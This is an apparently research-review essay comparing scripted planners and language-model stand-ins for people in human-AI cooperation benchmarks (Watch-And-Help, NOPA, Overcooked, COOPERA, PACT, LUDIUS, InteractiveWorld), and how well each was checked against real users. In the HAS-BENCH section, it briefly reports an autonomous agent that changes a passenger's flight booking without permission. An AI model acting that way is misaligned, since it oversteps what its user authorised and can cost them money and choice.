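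Puig and colleagues had a good reason for matching the interface to the planner. If people had been able to see into the next room, a difference in steps might have reflected what they could see rather than how they planned. The matched interface isolates the choice of actions, which the planner is supposed to imitate. But it also gave people fewer ways to behave differently from the planner, so the studies compare it with people who were already working under most of its restrictions.

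The players also did not get to know their helpers, because in the main study each player met a given helper two to four times, mixed in with the others. Someone who lives with a robot for months learns which jobs it does well and stops checking them, but a player who has just met it has to work out within one short episode whether it is useful. Some players managed this with HP-RG, whose mistakes were obvious, but subtler forms of adaptation would need more time.

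### Is a small check with people enough?

Puig and colleagues recommend a final test on real people, using a smaller but representative set of tasks, so they do not suggest that the scripted Alice should replace people altogether. In his doctoral thesis, *VirtualHome*, Puig Fernández (2023) similarly describes both challenges as a way to develop helpers safely and at scale before anyone puts them in a real home. *NOPA* follows this plan, with 100 test episodes run three times each with the planner, and then 10 episodes with people.

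The case for screening helpers with the scripted Alice and then testing every promising one with people is stronger than the claim that Alice and real users are comparable, because Alice only has to be good enough to pick out the promising helpers. This approach worked in the study with HP-RG, a helper with the wrong goal. Tests with Alice alone made HP-RG look more harmful than it was with people, and 30 trials with people were enough to reveal the error.

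The comparisons with real users were big enough to detect the stand-in's error because the error was large. A check with people can correct the stand-in's mistakes only if it is big enough to detect them, and the required size can be worked out from sample sizes given by Lakens. To have an 80% chance of showing that a helper does equally well with both kinds of partner, within ±0.3 standard deviations, a team would need about 96 pairs per helper, assuming the true difference is zero. That is nearly the whole first test set. Testing three helpers, with seven or eight trials per person, would take about 38 people, or more if each person's trials resemble one another. This is about three times the size of the Watch-And-Help study, but still far cheaper than using people throughout.

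The representative set also has to include the tasks on which the two partners are most likely to differ. The set of 30 tasks excluded those that mix two activities. On those tasks, HP often has a partly wrong goal and would behave more like HP-RG, the only helper for which the choice of partner made a significant difference.

Even a larger check would miss helpers that do badly with the scripted Alice but would do well with people, because only helpers that do well with her are tested with people. If a team drops a design because Alice never responds to its signals, it won't find out from a later study that people would have responded.

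## Does a helper built on the same planner still help real people?

A helper that uses the scripted Alice's own planner to predict her actions may work well with her and badly with anyone else. The one study that tested such a helper with people found no significant loss in performance, but it was small. Researchers have measured such losses more thoroughly in simpler games, where programs that expected a partner like themselves did much worse with partners modelled on people.

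### Where does the planner appear?

The same planner does up to four jobs in Watch-And-Help and its online version:

| Job | Watch-And-Help | Online Watch-And-Help |
|---|---|---|
| Playing Alice in training and most tests | Planner | Planner |
| Producing the recordings that train the goal network | Planner | Planner |
| Choosing the helper's actions | Planner for HP, its lower level for Hybrid | Planner, once the helper has picked a subgoal |
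| Predicting Alice's next actions | HP and Hybrid make no explicit prediction | Planner |

Using Alice's planner to choose the helper's actions is not a problem in itself. HP has to get a plate onto a table, and a planner that can do this for Alice can do it for HP. Sharing the planner may even lower HP's score with the scripted Alice, because HP and Alice run similar searches for the same goal and will sometimes choose the same plate.

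The risk comes from using the planner in place of a person. Hybrid trained beside the scripted Alice and could have learned to rely on her habits, although its results with real players gave no sign of this. The goal network is harder to judge because it learned only from the planner's recordings. Puig and colleagues do not mention making new recordings for their trials with real players, so the helpers probably still inferred the goal by watching the planner. If so, the trials tested whether HP and Hybrid could help a person, but not whether they could work out what a person wanted.

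### How does Online Watch-And-Help work?

*NOPA* introduces Online Watch-And-Help, in which the helper has no recording to learn from. It meets Alice at the start of her chore and has to infer her goal while she works. The 661 possible goals span five activities and differ in which objects she needs, how many, and where they go. The team trained a neural network on 6,000 episodes of the planner working alone and tested the helper on 100 episodes in two new apartments.

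The helper is also called NOPA, short for Neurally-guided Online Probabilistic Assistance. It works in four steps:

1. The network compares the home now with the home at the start and proposes 20 goals, some of which may be identical.
2. For each proposal, Alice's own planner predicts her next 15 steps.
3. When Alice acts, the helper drops every proposal whose predicted plan does not include that action. It draws 20 new proposals when none are left, or when the 15 steps have passed.
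4. The helper calculates a value for each possible subgoal and starts on the best one.

With the published settings, the value is

value = p × max(A − H, 0) − H − 5D

Here p is the share of the remaining proposals that involve the subgoal. A is the number of steps before Alice would achieve it herself (or 100 if that lies beyond the 15 predicted steps), and H is the number of steps the helper needs. D measures how much further the subgoal would take the home from its starting state. Including D encourages the helper to put back things Alice turns out not to need. Without it, the helper caused 11.2% more unnecessary changes.

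The helper can also choose a subgoal that is already met, which takes no steps and has a value of zero. It therefore stands still when every other subgoal has a negative value.

### A correct rejection

Suppose that 8 of the 20 proposals are about laying the kitchen table and the other 12 are about putting groceries in the fridge. (The figures are invented, but the situation resembles an example in *NOPA*.) One possible subgoal is a plate on the kitchen table. Alice would get one there in 15 steps and the helper could do it in 3. If moving one plate counts as a change of 1, the value is

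0.4 × 12 − 3 − 5 = −3.2

and the helper waits.

Alice then walks towards the dishwasher. The planner predicted this for the table goals, because the forks are in the dishwasher. For the fridge goals, it predicted that she would spend the next 15 steps on the apples and cupcakes beside her, so the helper drops all 12 fridge goals. This raises p from 0.4 to 1 and the value becomes 12 − 8 = 4, so the helper goes to get the plate.

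The helper was more hesitant in the recorded episode. It ruled out goals involving apples and salmon at step 2, when Alice headed for the dishwasher. But it did not go for a plate until step 9, after she had picked up a fork.

### The same rejection with a person

Now suppose a real player wants groceries in the fridge but has misread her list, so she starts by walking towards the dishwasher. The helper does the same calculation as before, but this time it drops the 12 correct proposals, keeps the 8 wrong ones, and goes to get a plate she doesn't want.

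The helper can recover quickly when the player notices her mistake and turns to the apples. None of its 8 remaining plans includes that action, so it drops those too and draws 20 new goals. The network proposes goals from how the home has changed, so a short walk in the wrong direction should have little effect on the new proposals. The player has lost a few steps of help, and the helper can put the plate back.

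Hesitation causes a different problem. If a player uses a step to turn on the spot, that action probably fits none of the plans. Taken literally, the rule then drops every proposal, right or wrong. The helper starts again from a home that has not changed and loses whatever it had inferred from the direction the player was walking.

Someone who is trying to show the helper their goal can also cause it to reject that goal. In the earlier example, Alice fetched a wine glass before the nearer plates to make her goal clear. If the plates take up all 15 steps of the planner's plan for that goal, the plan doesn't include the glass, and the helper rejects the goal because Alice fetched the glass. If the glass comes later in the same 15 steps, the helper keeps the goal, because the published rule checks whether an action is in the plan but not when. Even after a wrong rejection, the helper may recover,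 because a wine glass has left its place and the network's next proposals should favour goals that need one.

Small differences in how well a person's actions match the predicted plan add up quickly. Suppose each action she takes has probability q of being in the plan predicted for her true goal. If the actions are independent, a correct proposal survives all 15 steps with probability q¹⁵, which is 0.86 when q is 0.99, 0.46 when q is 0.95, and 0.21 when q is 0.9. Several proposals can share the right goal but have different plans, which improves the odds. Even the scripted Alice does not reach q = 1, because her search is partly random, but she should come closer than most people.

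A gentler rule would lower a proposal's weight without dropping it. If one unexpected action cut the weight to 40%, p in the example would rise to 8 ÷ (8 + 4.8) = 0.625. The plate would then have a value of −0.5, so the helper would wait for more evidence. That would help the player who misread her list but delay the helper when Alice really was laying the table. Tests with the scripted Alice favour the strict rule because she seldom does anything her planner would not predict.

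### What difference does seeing the whole home make?

In Online Watch-And-Help, both agents see the whole home, so the helper can predict Alice's plan from the goal and the current state. In the original task, the helper would also have to know where she guesses the objects are.

Suppose a fork is in one of five closed cabinets, and the cabinet Alice goes to first is chosen at random, as is the cabinet in each of the helper's predictions. A proposal with the right goal has a 1 in 5 chance of predicting her first cabinet correctly. If four proposals have the right goal, there is a 0.8⁴ = 41% chance that all four predict the wrong cabinet and the helper drops them all. The method would therefore often make mistakes even with the scripted Alice, unless the helper tracked her belief as well as her goal. *NOPA* leaves partial observability for future work.

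The full view also makes people easier to predict, because nobody has to search. If a person and a planner can both see three forks in the dishwasher, both will probably walk to it.

### Did the shared planner inflate NOPA's results?

A helper built on the same planner probably did help real people to some extent, but the published results do not show by how much. With the scripted Alice, NOPA had the highest speedup of all the helpers that had to infer the goal. (A helper that knew the goal reached a speedup of 1.29, so the task took roughly 44% of the steps Alice needed alone.) Removing the rejection step made NOPA significantly worse, but the team measured that step's benefit only when the same program produced both the predictions and the behaviour.

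The trials with people did not include the version of NOPA without the rejection step, so we can't tell whether rejecting goals still helps when a person is doing the chore. NOPA still outperformed the planner that pursues the single most probable goal, but it also chooses subgoals more cautiously, which alone could explain the difference.

However, the user study detected no loss, and there are good reasons why the method might transfer to real people. The network's input is which objects have moved, so two plates on a table look the same to it whether a person or a planner put them there. The helper also renews its proposals often, which limits the harm from a wrong rejection.

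### What happened in Overcooked?

Carroll and colleagues tested something close to a shared planner in their simplified cooking game. Their coupled planner computed the best joint plan for both cooks, took its own first action, and replanned after each of its partner's actions. It scored very well with a copy of itself. Despite the constant replanning, its score fell sharply with a model trained to imitate recorded human players, partly because it planned for a partner who moved as efficiently as possible.

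A planner with an exact model of the clone did much better, but a nearly correct model was not enough. The team had trained two clones on different halves of the same recordings. When a planner with a model of one clone was paired with the other, the two often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and scored little or nothing. Both always chose the action they rated highest, so nothing broke the loop. NOPA is partly protected from this because it keeps drawing new goals. Even so, the Overcooked planner's good scores with the partner it modeled did not predict how badly it would do with a slightly different one.

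The gap was smaller with real people. The team assigned 60 players to one of three AI cooks, which had trained with copies of themselves, in a small population of AI cooks, or with a clone of human players. The clone-trained cook earned significantly more than the self-trained cook (p = .01) and the population-trained cook (p < .01). It did better in three of the five kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two. When the researchers put back the games they had excluded because players were not cooperating, its lead over the self-trained cook fell just short of significance (p = .06).

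Carroll and colleagues suggest that the gap shrank because people learn how a rigid partner behaves and work around it. In one kitchen, the self-trained cooks stuck to a particular route for delivering soup, and players learned to keep out of the way. This is consistent with the results for HP-RG, the helper with a random goal, which looked more harmful with the scripted Alice than with people. A stand-in that cannot adapt can therefore make a helper that predicts it well look better than it would with people, and one that predicts it poorly look worse.

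When people adapt to a partner, the team does not always perform better. In an Overcooked study from *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), people working with an AI cook gradually took over a larger share of the deliveries, but the pair's performance did not change. A helper built to assume that its partner keeps doing the same jobs would have predicted these people's actions less and less accurately.

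### Does training with varied partners help?

One answer is to train a helper with many different partners. In a method called fictitious co-play, researchers train several AI cooks separately, keep half-trained copies as weaker partners, then train a final cook with all of them.

The partners also need different preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a kitchen where onion soup is the quickest way to score, so every partner in the training group learns to make it. The resulting helper spoils the soup of a person who prefers tomatoes. Changing the search settings of the scripted Alice would have a similar limitation, because it would make her quicker or slower but wouldn't make her leave a disputed wine glass until last.

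A helper trained with sufficiently varied partners can work well with people. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) presents an AI cook trained with partners that have deliberately different habits. In a user study in one ring-shaped kitchen, it was the only AI cook to beat the average score people achieved with an expert human partner (p = 0.045).

In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) vary the kitchens as well. They train a group of AI cooks across many computer-generated kitchens and then train a final cook with that group. The final cook also learns to predict the next state of the game, which requires it to anticipate its partner. In their study, 73 people played with six AI cooks in two kitchens. The final cook earned significantly more than any of the others, even though four of them had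 trained in those kitchens and it had not. People also rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating.

Most Overcooked research varies the partner but trains and tests in the same kitchen. Watch-And-Help trains in five apartments and tests in two new ones, but uses the same planner as Alice in all of them. Zhang and colleagues tested a similar arrangement in a simple game where two agents score only if they both go to the same place. An agent trained in varied layouts, but only with itself, did well in new layouts. When its partner was new too, it scored about half as much as an agent trained with their method.

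The loss should be smaller in a household task, because putting the right plate on the table makes progress on the task whatever Alice does next. But the result means that a helper's success in an unfamiliar apartment is poor evidence that it will work well with an unfamiliar person.

### What if the helper expects a more human partner?

Laidlaw and colleagues tested how different partner models affect an assistant in a Minecraft game where, as in Online Watch-And-Help, the assistant doesn't know the goal. They trained a separate assistant with each of their eight simulated players, then tested every assistant with all eight. The assistants trained with players that combined cloning and tree search did best, and those trained with the two players built purely for efficiency did worst.

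This is the most direct evidence that expecting an efficient planner makes an assistant worse with other partners. But all the partners in that comparison were simulated, and the team did not test the worst assistants on people.

The team tested an assistant trained with one of the mixtures. In 1,000 simulated episodes, it cut the simulated player's building actions from 245 to 179, while the pair completed slightly more of the house. Another assistant, trained to imitate an expert human helper, cut them only to 241. The team then asked 16 people to build a house alone, with each of these assistants, and with an expert human. The participants did not know which assistant they had. They needed significantly fewer actions with the first assistant than alone, and rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human expert. Results with the simulated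 player therefore correctly predicted that the first assistant would be more useful to people and that the imitator would hardly help.

The mixture has a setting for how closely the search follows the clone. At the loosest of the three reported values, the simulated player completed 82% of the house in ten minutes, close to the 80% that people managed, and predicted people's actions with a cross entropy of 2.28 (lower is better). At the tightest, the cross entropy improved to 1.91, but the player completed only 65% of the house. The team chose a value in between. The scripted Alice's planner uses no recordings of people, so it has no such setting.

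A similar mixture might work in Watch-And-Help. A clone would predict a person's next action, and the planner would make sure the chore got done. This would answer Puig and colleagues' objection that imitators cannot reliably finish complex tasks. Their two studies with players also produced up to 150 episodes of people playing Alice, 60 alone and 90 with a helper, compared with the 18 episodes behind the Minecraft clones. The Minecraft episodes were probably longer, though, and the players could see the building site and the plan. A clone of someone searching a home would also have to learn where that person expects to find a fork, and 150 episodes from at most 18 people may not be enough for that.

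## What have later benchmarks used instead, and were those stand-ins checked against people?

Several recent household benchmarks have a language model play the person. Unlike the scripted Alice, this simulated person can have habits, answer questions or act on suggestions. But the checks against real people are still small, and they mostly gave people little chance to do anything unexpected.

The table compares the scripted Alice with the stand-ins in four of these benchmarks. COOPERA and PACT use the same simulated people, each with a profile and a daily routine. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a robot responds sensibly to the residents of a home over a simulated week. *InteractiveWorld* tests AI assistants that see through a person's smart glasses and can only talk, so the person does all the physical work.

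| Benchmark | Who plays the person | Response to the helper | Communication | Check against people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch-And-Help | Hand-built planner | Reacts only to changes in the home | None | 6 people alone, 12 with helpers |
| COOPERA | Llama-3.1-8B with a profile | Judges the help at the end of the day | End-of-day feedback | Routines of 6 people; 6 people in the role |
| PACT | COOPERA's simulated people | Answers questions, then judges the help | Answers and feedback | Comparison with real users' routines |
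| LUDIUS | GLM-5.3 Flash, mostly choosing from written reactions | Reacts within an episode | Speech | Annotators checked the scoring |
| InteractiveWorld | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Follows instructions | Speech | 3 people in the role |

Unlike the people in the grid experiments, none of these stand-ins chooses its actions to reveal its goal, as far as the published descriptions show. Some teach the robot in words instead. The simulated person in COOPERA tells the robot in the evening which of its guesses were right, and a LUDIUS resident may mention a favourite drink on Tuesday that the robot should remember on Thursday.

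### The earlier successors

Researchers first used language models in this work as helpers. CoELA tested agents driven by language models on a cooperative version of Watch-And-Help. Other benchmarks changed what the person can do. Smart Help gives the main agent limited abilities, and Kim and colleagues describe CHAIC as a test of whether a robot adapts its help to a partner's constraints.

Limited abilities change what counts as useful help. The scripted Alice can do every part of her chore, so a helper mainly saves her time. If she couldn't reach the top shelf, a helper that fetched the glasses from it would let her finish, even if it took a long route. A helper that fetched the nearest plate instead would save her a few steps, but she still couldn't finish.

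The Habitat 3.0 simulator and PARTNR both pair robots with simulated people and also involve real people, according to the survey of related work in *InteractiveWorld*. Ma and colleagues argue that the simulated people in such platforms move plausibly but lack the complexity and variety of human behaviour. They built COOPERA to add that complexity and variety.

### Does a profile make a realistic person?

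Each simulated person in COOPERA starts as a short profile from a collection of synthetic personas. A language model expands the profile into a self-description, using a made-up conversation with another persona. It also rates the person from 1 to 5 on the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extroversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Each simulated hour, the model receives the description, the ratings, the time and the person's most relevant earlier activities, and proposes what the person should do next.

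The prompt for choosing tasks mentions a robot, but these inputs do not describe what it has done, except perhaps through where the objects now are. So during the day, the simulated person resembles the scripted Alice, who also responds to the home and not to the helper. In the evening, unlike Alice, the person marks each of the robot's suggestions right or wrong and gives a reason, and the robot learns from this for the next day.

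Ma and colleagues first tested whether their simulated people differ from one another. A classifier identified which of ten simulated people had produced a set of intentions 99.5% of the time, and 83% of the time when given their tasks instead. In two studies with 25 human participants each, people shown three routines picked the one that fitted a profile 76.4% of the time, and matched descriptions to routines with 71.2% accuracy.

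These results show that the simulated people are distinct, but real people may be less so. The prompt requires every intention to fit the person's Big Five ratings and to "reflect all aspects of the profile". A real yoga teacher spends many hours a week on things unrelated to yoga. If the simulated one rarely does, a robot will learn her habits faster than it would learn a real person's. Ma and colleagues don't report how well the classifier could tell real people apart, which would help to show whether the simulated people are too distinct.

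#### Comparing routines

To compare the language model with real people, the team had six people describe their personalities and record their intentions for five days. The model used the descriptions to write its own version of those days. The team then measured how close the two texts were in meaning, using two standard programs that convert text to numbers.

| Text compared with the person's record | First program | Second program |
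|---|---|---|
| Written from that person's description | 0.810 | 0.772 |
| Written from another person's description | 0.523 | 0.543 |
| Written without a description | 0.554 | 0.537 |

The description clearly helps, but only if it describes the right person. The team merged each set of intentions into one paragraph and removed the times of day, because identical labels such as "9am" would make any two routines look similar. As a result, the score probably reflects little about when people do things. Someone who reads in the morning and cleans in the evening would produce much the same paragraph as someone who does the reverse. COOPERA's robot uses the time of day to predict what a person wants, so a stand-in that did the right activities at the wrong hours would train it to make wrong predictions.

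The table also gives no upper limit for the score. Two weeks in the same person's life differ, so a score of 0.81 would be more impressive if those two weeks scored 0.85 against each other than if they scored 0.99.

#### Comparing the robot's success

A more useful test is whether the robot does equally well with real and simulated people. In one version of this test, Ma and colleagues had the robot work with the recorded routines of six people, which a language model broke down into tasks. In the other, six people replaced the language model and typed what they wanted to do, choosing from objects and movements the system offered. The figures are the robot's success rate on the last day, as an F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

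| Who plays the person | Same person, same home | Same person, different homes | Different people, same home | Different people, different homes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 0.505 | 0.465 | 0.439 | 0.344 |
| Recorded routines | 0.498 | 0.471 | 0.426 | 0.322 |
| People taking part live | 0.488 | 0.467 | 0.431 | 0.349 |

The largest gap between real and simulated people is 0.022. When the robot worked with different people in the same home, stopping it from learning about a person's traits cut its score from 0.439 to 0.239. A difference of 0.2 between two robots would probably not come from the choice of stand-in.

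Still, the automatic scoring is less precise than the small gap suggests. When eight people judged a sample of episodes, their scores for this robot differed from the automatic ones by 0.085 to 0.12 on average. Errors in both directions can cancel out over many episodes, so the averages in the table may be more accurate than the scores for single episodes, but the close match could be partly luck.

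The set-up also removed much of what makes people hard to help. A recorded routine doesn't change when the robot does something annoying. The live participants had one short session, and they told the team they had followed their usual weekly routine from memory. Ma and colleagues think this made them more consistent than people living through the day, whose plans change with their mood and the weather. That would explain why real people were no harder for the robot to help, but it also means the live test was probably easier than helping in a real home.

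The published scores with real people cover only one robot, so they support COOPERA's estimate of how well that robot works but can't show whether people would rank several robots in the same order as COOPERA does.

### What if the robot can ask?

When PACT's robot asks a question, the simulator generates the answer from a hidden record of the person's current intention and the help they need. The robot never encounters someone who hasn't decided yet, or who says "whatever you think" because they are busy.

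He and colleagues score robots with a measure called clarification utility:

utility = accuracy ÷ (1 + questions per step)

A question therefore carries the same penalty as an extra step in which the robot does nothing useful. This discourages unnecessary questions, but whether a question is worth the penalty depends heavily on how good the answer is.

In an invented example, a robot that never asks is right in 50% of steps, so its utility is 0.5. Another robot asks in the 40% of steps where it is least certain and would otherwise be right only 20% of the time. If the answers always lead it to the right action, its accuracy rises to 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.82 and its utility is 0.82 ÷ 1.4 = 0.59, so asking is worthwhile by this measure. If real people's answers are vaguer and raise its accuracy in those steps only to 60%, its overall accuracy is 0.66 and its utility is 0.47, which is lower than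 if it had never asked.

He and colleagues compare their simulated people's behaviour with real users' routines. This comparison can support the choice of activities, but it doesn't test the simulated people's answers to the robot's questions, and PACT's main addition to COOPERA depends on those answers. To test them, a study would need to have a robot interrupt people at home and record what they say, including how they react to repeated questions in one morning.

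### Residents who mostly follow a script

LUDIUS simulates residents with a combination of prewritten material and a language model. The residents include an older married couple, an engaged couple and two roommates. One model drafts the week's events, the dialogue and a list of possible reactions for each episode, and human reviewers check the drafts. During the episode, a second model, GLM-5.3 Flash, chooses which resident should respond and uses a prewritten reaction if one fits. Otherwise, it generates a response or leaves the resident silent.

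In one episode, a young child called Lily mistakes a cup of wine for juice and asks the robot for it. If the robot tells her it's wine, her written reaction is to ask for water. If the robot hands her the cup, she takes it without a word. When the robot put the cup away and offered her fruit, the model generated an unscripted protest.

Kim and colleagues checked how often the written reactions were enough. Across all 750 scored episodes, each played once by GPT-6 Astra and once by Claude Fable 5.2, 84% of the residents' responses were written reactions, 10% were new and 6% were silence. The new responses changed whether the robot passed in only 6 of the 1,500 runs.

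This makes the residents nearly as repeatable as a script but still lets them respond to what the robot says. The check only measures coverage, though, and a written reaction can fit the situation without being what a real child would do. The figures also come from two of the strongest robots in the study. GPT-4o passed only 24.3% of the episodes, compared with 83.5% for GPT-6 Astra, and a robot that often acts strangely will probably create more situations that the written reactions don't cover.

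People helped check the scoring. When an episode depends on what the robot says, another language model marks the reply, and it agreed with the majority of three human annotators on about 90% of sampled items. The annotators assessed the robot's replies, so this check didn't test whether the residents behave like people. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the residents may react differently from real people.

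The residents also don't respond to the robot's earlier mistakes. Before each episode, the robot receives a history of the week in which it responded correctly every time, whatever it really did. This keeps an early mistake from affecting the results of later episodes, but it removes a common way people adapt. In one episode, Theo asks the robot to keep a wedding slideshow secret from his fiancée, Aria. A robot that tells her fails, but the error never enters the history for later episodes. A real Theo would stop telling the robot his secrets and might stop asking it for help.

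### A person who does as they are told

*InteractiveWorld* uses Gemini 3.1 Pro to play the person. The assistant sees what the person sees and gives instructions, which Gemini turns into actions while taking almost no initiative. The benchmark has 120 tasks, such as putting away chemicals in a laboratory, cooking for guests with allergies, or finding something the person stored earlier.

The stand-in's prompt tells it to follow the assistant faithfully and to ask a short question if an instruction is unclear. It must not work out the answer itself, repair a bad plan, or decide where to search for a lost object. In tasks about helping a blind user, it receives no images. If it gives away the answer in some other way, the team discards the run and repeats it.

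Under these rules, the result depends on the assistant. The simulated person completes every task with perfect instructions and none without help. With help from Claude Fable 5.1, the best of the 12 assistants tested, it completed 41.7% of the tasks.

A real person would finish some of the tasks alone. In one task, somebody has put two squeegees in a lidded box inside a cabinet in another room and can't remember where they are. Most people would start looking in cabinets themselves. If people could complete 30% of the tasks without help, an assistant with a success rate of 41.7% would raise that by less than 12 percentage points. Watch-And-Help avoids this problem by comparing each helper with what Alice does alone.

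The rules are more reasonable for other tasks. A compliant stand-in is most realistic when the person depends on what the assistant knows. For example, a new laboratory worker may not know which chemicals are safe to store together, and a blind user may have no other way to tell which of two identical cartons is the milk.

#### What happened with three real people?

The team then had three people take the simulated person's place in the simulator. The test covered 36 of the tasks, six from each category, and four assistants. The table gives the number of tasks completed.

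| Assistant | Gemini 3.1 Pro as the person | Four models as the person (range) | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 13 | 13–15 | 15 | 16 | 15 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 9 | 8–9 | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10 | 8–11 | 8 | 11 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | 5–8 | 8 | 8 | 7 |

Fable came first and Gemini came last or tied for last, whoever played the person. Each assistant's average with real people was within 6.5 percentage points of its result with the usual stand-in.

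The middle of the ranking is less certain. GPT-5.6 did slightly better than Muse with Gemini as the person, but with the three real people, Muse did better once and the two tied twice. Fable's lead over the runner-up was also smaller with Gemini, at three tasks, than with real people, where it averaged more than five. These differences are only a few tasks, so they could easily be due to chance.

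Similar overall success rates can come from success on different tasks, so the team also compared the results for Fable task by task. Gemini's outcomes matched those of the three people on 30, 33 and 28 of the 36 tasks, an average of 84.3%. Outcomes for pairs of real people matched on 85.2% of tasks.

Some of this agreement would occur by chance. If two people each complete about 40% of the tasks, they will have the same outcome on about 52% of them even if their successes are unrelated. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by setting chance agreement to 0 and perfect agreement to 1. Calculated from the published figures, kappa averages about 0.67 between Gemini and the real people, almost as high as the average of about 0.70 between the real people.

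#### What does the agreement show?

The comparison with three participants shows that when the assistant's instructions are followed, it matters little whether a person or Gemini follows them. The published account doesn't say what the participants were told or whether they were free to ignore the assistant, so the comparison doesn't show that people would follow its instructions.

Judging by their scores, the participants seem to have mostly done what the assistant said. Each participant's results cover the same 36 tasks with all four assistants, so by the second assistant they could have known where the squeegees were. Yet with Gemini they completed only seven or eight of the 36 tasks. They would probably have completed more if they had acted on their own judgement, although the assistant may also have ended some tasks too early, since only it can declare a task finished.

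Most of the agreement between real and simulated people may come from the assistant's own errors. Across the 12 assistants, 70.4% to 85.7% of failures began with the assistant misreading the scene or losing track of what had happened. If the assistant misreads the label on a bottle, the bottle goes in the wrong place whoever carries it. Real and simulated people would then fail the same tasks even if they behaved very differently.

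Agreement on outcomes also doesn't show how people reached them. In the successful tasks with a blind user, Fable needed 6.75 times as many actions as perfect instructions would have taken. The stand-in carried out all of them, but a blind person cleaning up broken glass might well have given up on the assistant and asked a neighbour for help.

*InteractiveWorld* describes its evidence as preliminary support for using prompted models to represent "human instruction following", and notes that it is not a statistical test of equivalence. The team plans to make the simulated person more realistic and to add users with different personalities and skill levels.

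### How much does the choice of simulated person matter?

Changing the model that plays the person in *InteractiveWorld* moved an assistant's score by up to three tasks out of 36, or 8.3 percentage points. On the full benchmark, the assistants in second to sixth place are within 3.3 points of each other, so a different stand-in could reorder them. However, part of the 8.3 points is presumably chance variation, because there were so few tasks.

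The GPT-5.6 assistant seems to have done better with a copy of itself. When GPT-5.6 played the person, the GPT-5.6 assistant completed 11 tasks, its best result with any partner, while the other three assistants had their worst results or tied for them. This is weak evidence, because the other three models show no such pattern. Fable, for instance, did no better with Fable as the person than with Gemini. But the risk is the same as with a helper built on the scripted Alice's planner, and a benchmark can avoid it by never letting one model play both roles.

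In a separate test with four models in both roles, the team measured the average share of objectives completed in the three categories that depend most on the person. All four assistants did best when Gemini played the person, which the team takes as a sign that Gemini is a good stand-in. But the result shows that Gemini follows instructions well, and if a stand-in does that better than people do, every assistant will look more useful than it is. The comparison with the three participants is much stronger evidence, and it gives no sign of this problem for Fable, which did slightly better with people.

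How much control the person has may matter more than which model plays them. *HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) varies this control across five levels, from an agent that works alone to a person who stays in charge throughout. Each level specifies whether the person may supply missing information, correct the agent's work, or approve and veto its actions. The benchmark covers six areas, including customer service, coding and bargaining, but not housework.

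In their example, a passenger wants to move to the cheapest economy flights the next day. When the agent works alone, it keeps the original business-class cabin and changes the booking without permission. When the person is an equal partner, the agent asks about the cabin and makes the correct change. When the person leads, the result is also correct, but the conversation takes 50% more turns.

Across the whole benchmark, equal partnership raised the task score by up to 36.7 points over full automation and turned up to 65.4% of failed tasks into successes. These are the largest gains in any setting, and they measure the effect of involving a person at all, so we can't compare them directly with the 8.3 points above. Wu and colleagues also found that more involvement can bring smaller gains or losses, and that the most useful kind of intervention depends on the person. A benchmark that keeps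 the person at one level of involvement therefore determines much of what its helpers can achieve.

InteractiveWorld is unusual in that the person does all of the work but makes almost none of the decisions, whereas the scripted Alice makes all of her own decisions.

### How do planners and language models go wrong?

Scripted planners and compliant language models tend to skew a helper's results in opposite directions. The scripted Alice finishes nearly all of even the harder Watch-And-Help tasks alone, while InteractiveWorld's simulated person finishes none alone. Helpers that rely on people to listen, wait or divide up the work score too low when tested with a planner. A compliant language model doesn't get bored, so helpers that give long or tiresome instructions score too high with it.

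They also respond differently to a helper with the wrong idea. In the wine-glass case, the scripted Alice kept putting the glass back on the table, while a real player left it until last. A simulated person prompted like the one in InteractiveWorld would put the glass in the dishwasher if the assistant said so. The benchmark would rightly count the failed task against the assistant, but it wouldn't show that a real person would most likely have said no.

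Both faults can be avoided. The language model is compliant because it was prompted to be, and LUDIUS's residents protest when the robot takes their drink away. If the model is prompted to resist, though, someone has to decide how often it should, and none of these benchmarks has measured how often people do.

Experiments are easier to repeat with a scripted planner than with a language model. A language model experiment can be repeated only while the same version remains available, and a company can withdraw a model that it offers only as a service. Kim and colleagues chose a model with published weights for their residents so that they could keep it unchanged. COOPERA's Llama model is also open, but the team sets it to vary its answers because they want a person's behaviour to differ from one Monday to the next. The main results in InteractiveWorld depend on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google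 controls.

Language models also make results harder to explain. If the scripted Alice walks to the wrong room, we can look up the guess that sent her there. But a language model that misinterprets "the cabinet on the left" may have misread the picture, failed to use an earlier instruction or repeated a pattern from its training. A real person might or might not have made the same mistake.

A stand-in could combine a planner with a language model. The warning tasks in *InteractiveWorld* already work somewhat like this. The simulated person follows a hidden list of actions, one at a time, and departs from it only when the assistant gives a clear instruction. A planner could supply that list. Alice would plan as she does now, and a language model would handle what the helper says to her and change her subgoals to match.

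In the earlier example with two plates, the helper could say "I'll get the one on the sideboard". If Alice then crossed that plate off her list, she would go straight to the bedroom, and they would have both plates after 6 steps instead of 14. The language model would decide only whether to accept the offer, and the planner would do the rest, so most of her behaviour would stay repeatable.

That decision would still need evidence from people. In the table-carrying experiments, some participants gave way to the robot and others never did, so an Alice who always gave way would be as unrealistic as one who never did. The wine glass is an even harder case, because she should let the helper fetch the glass but not decide where it belongs.
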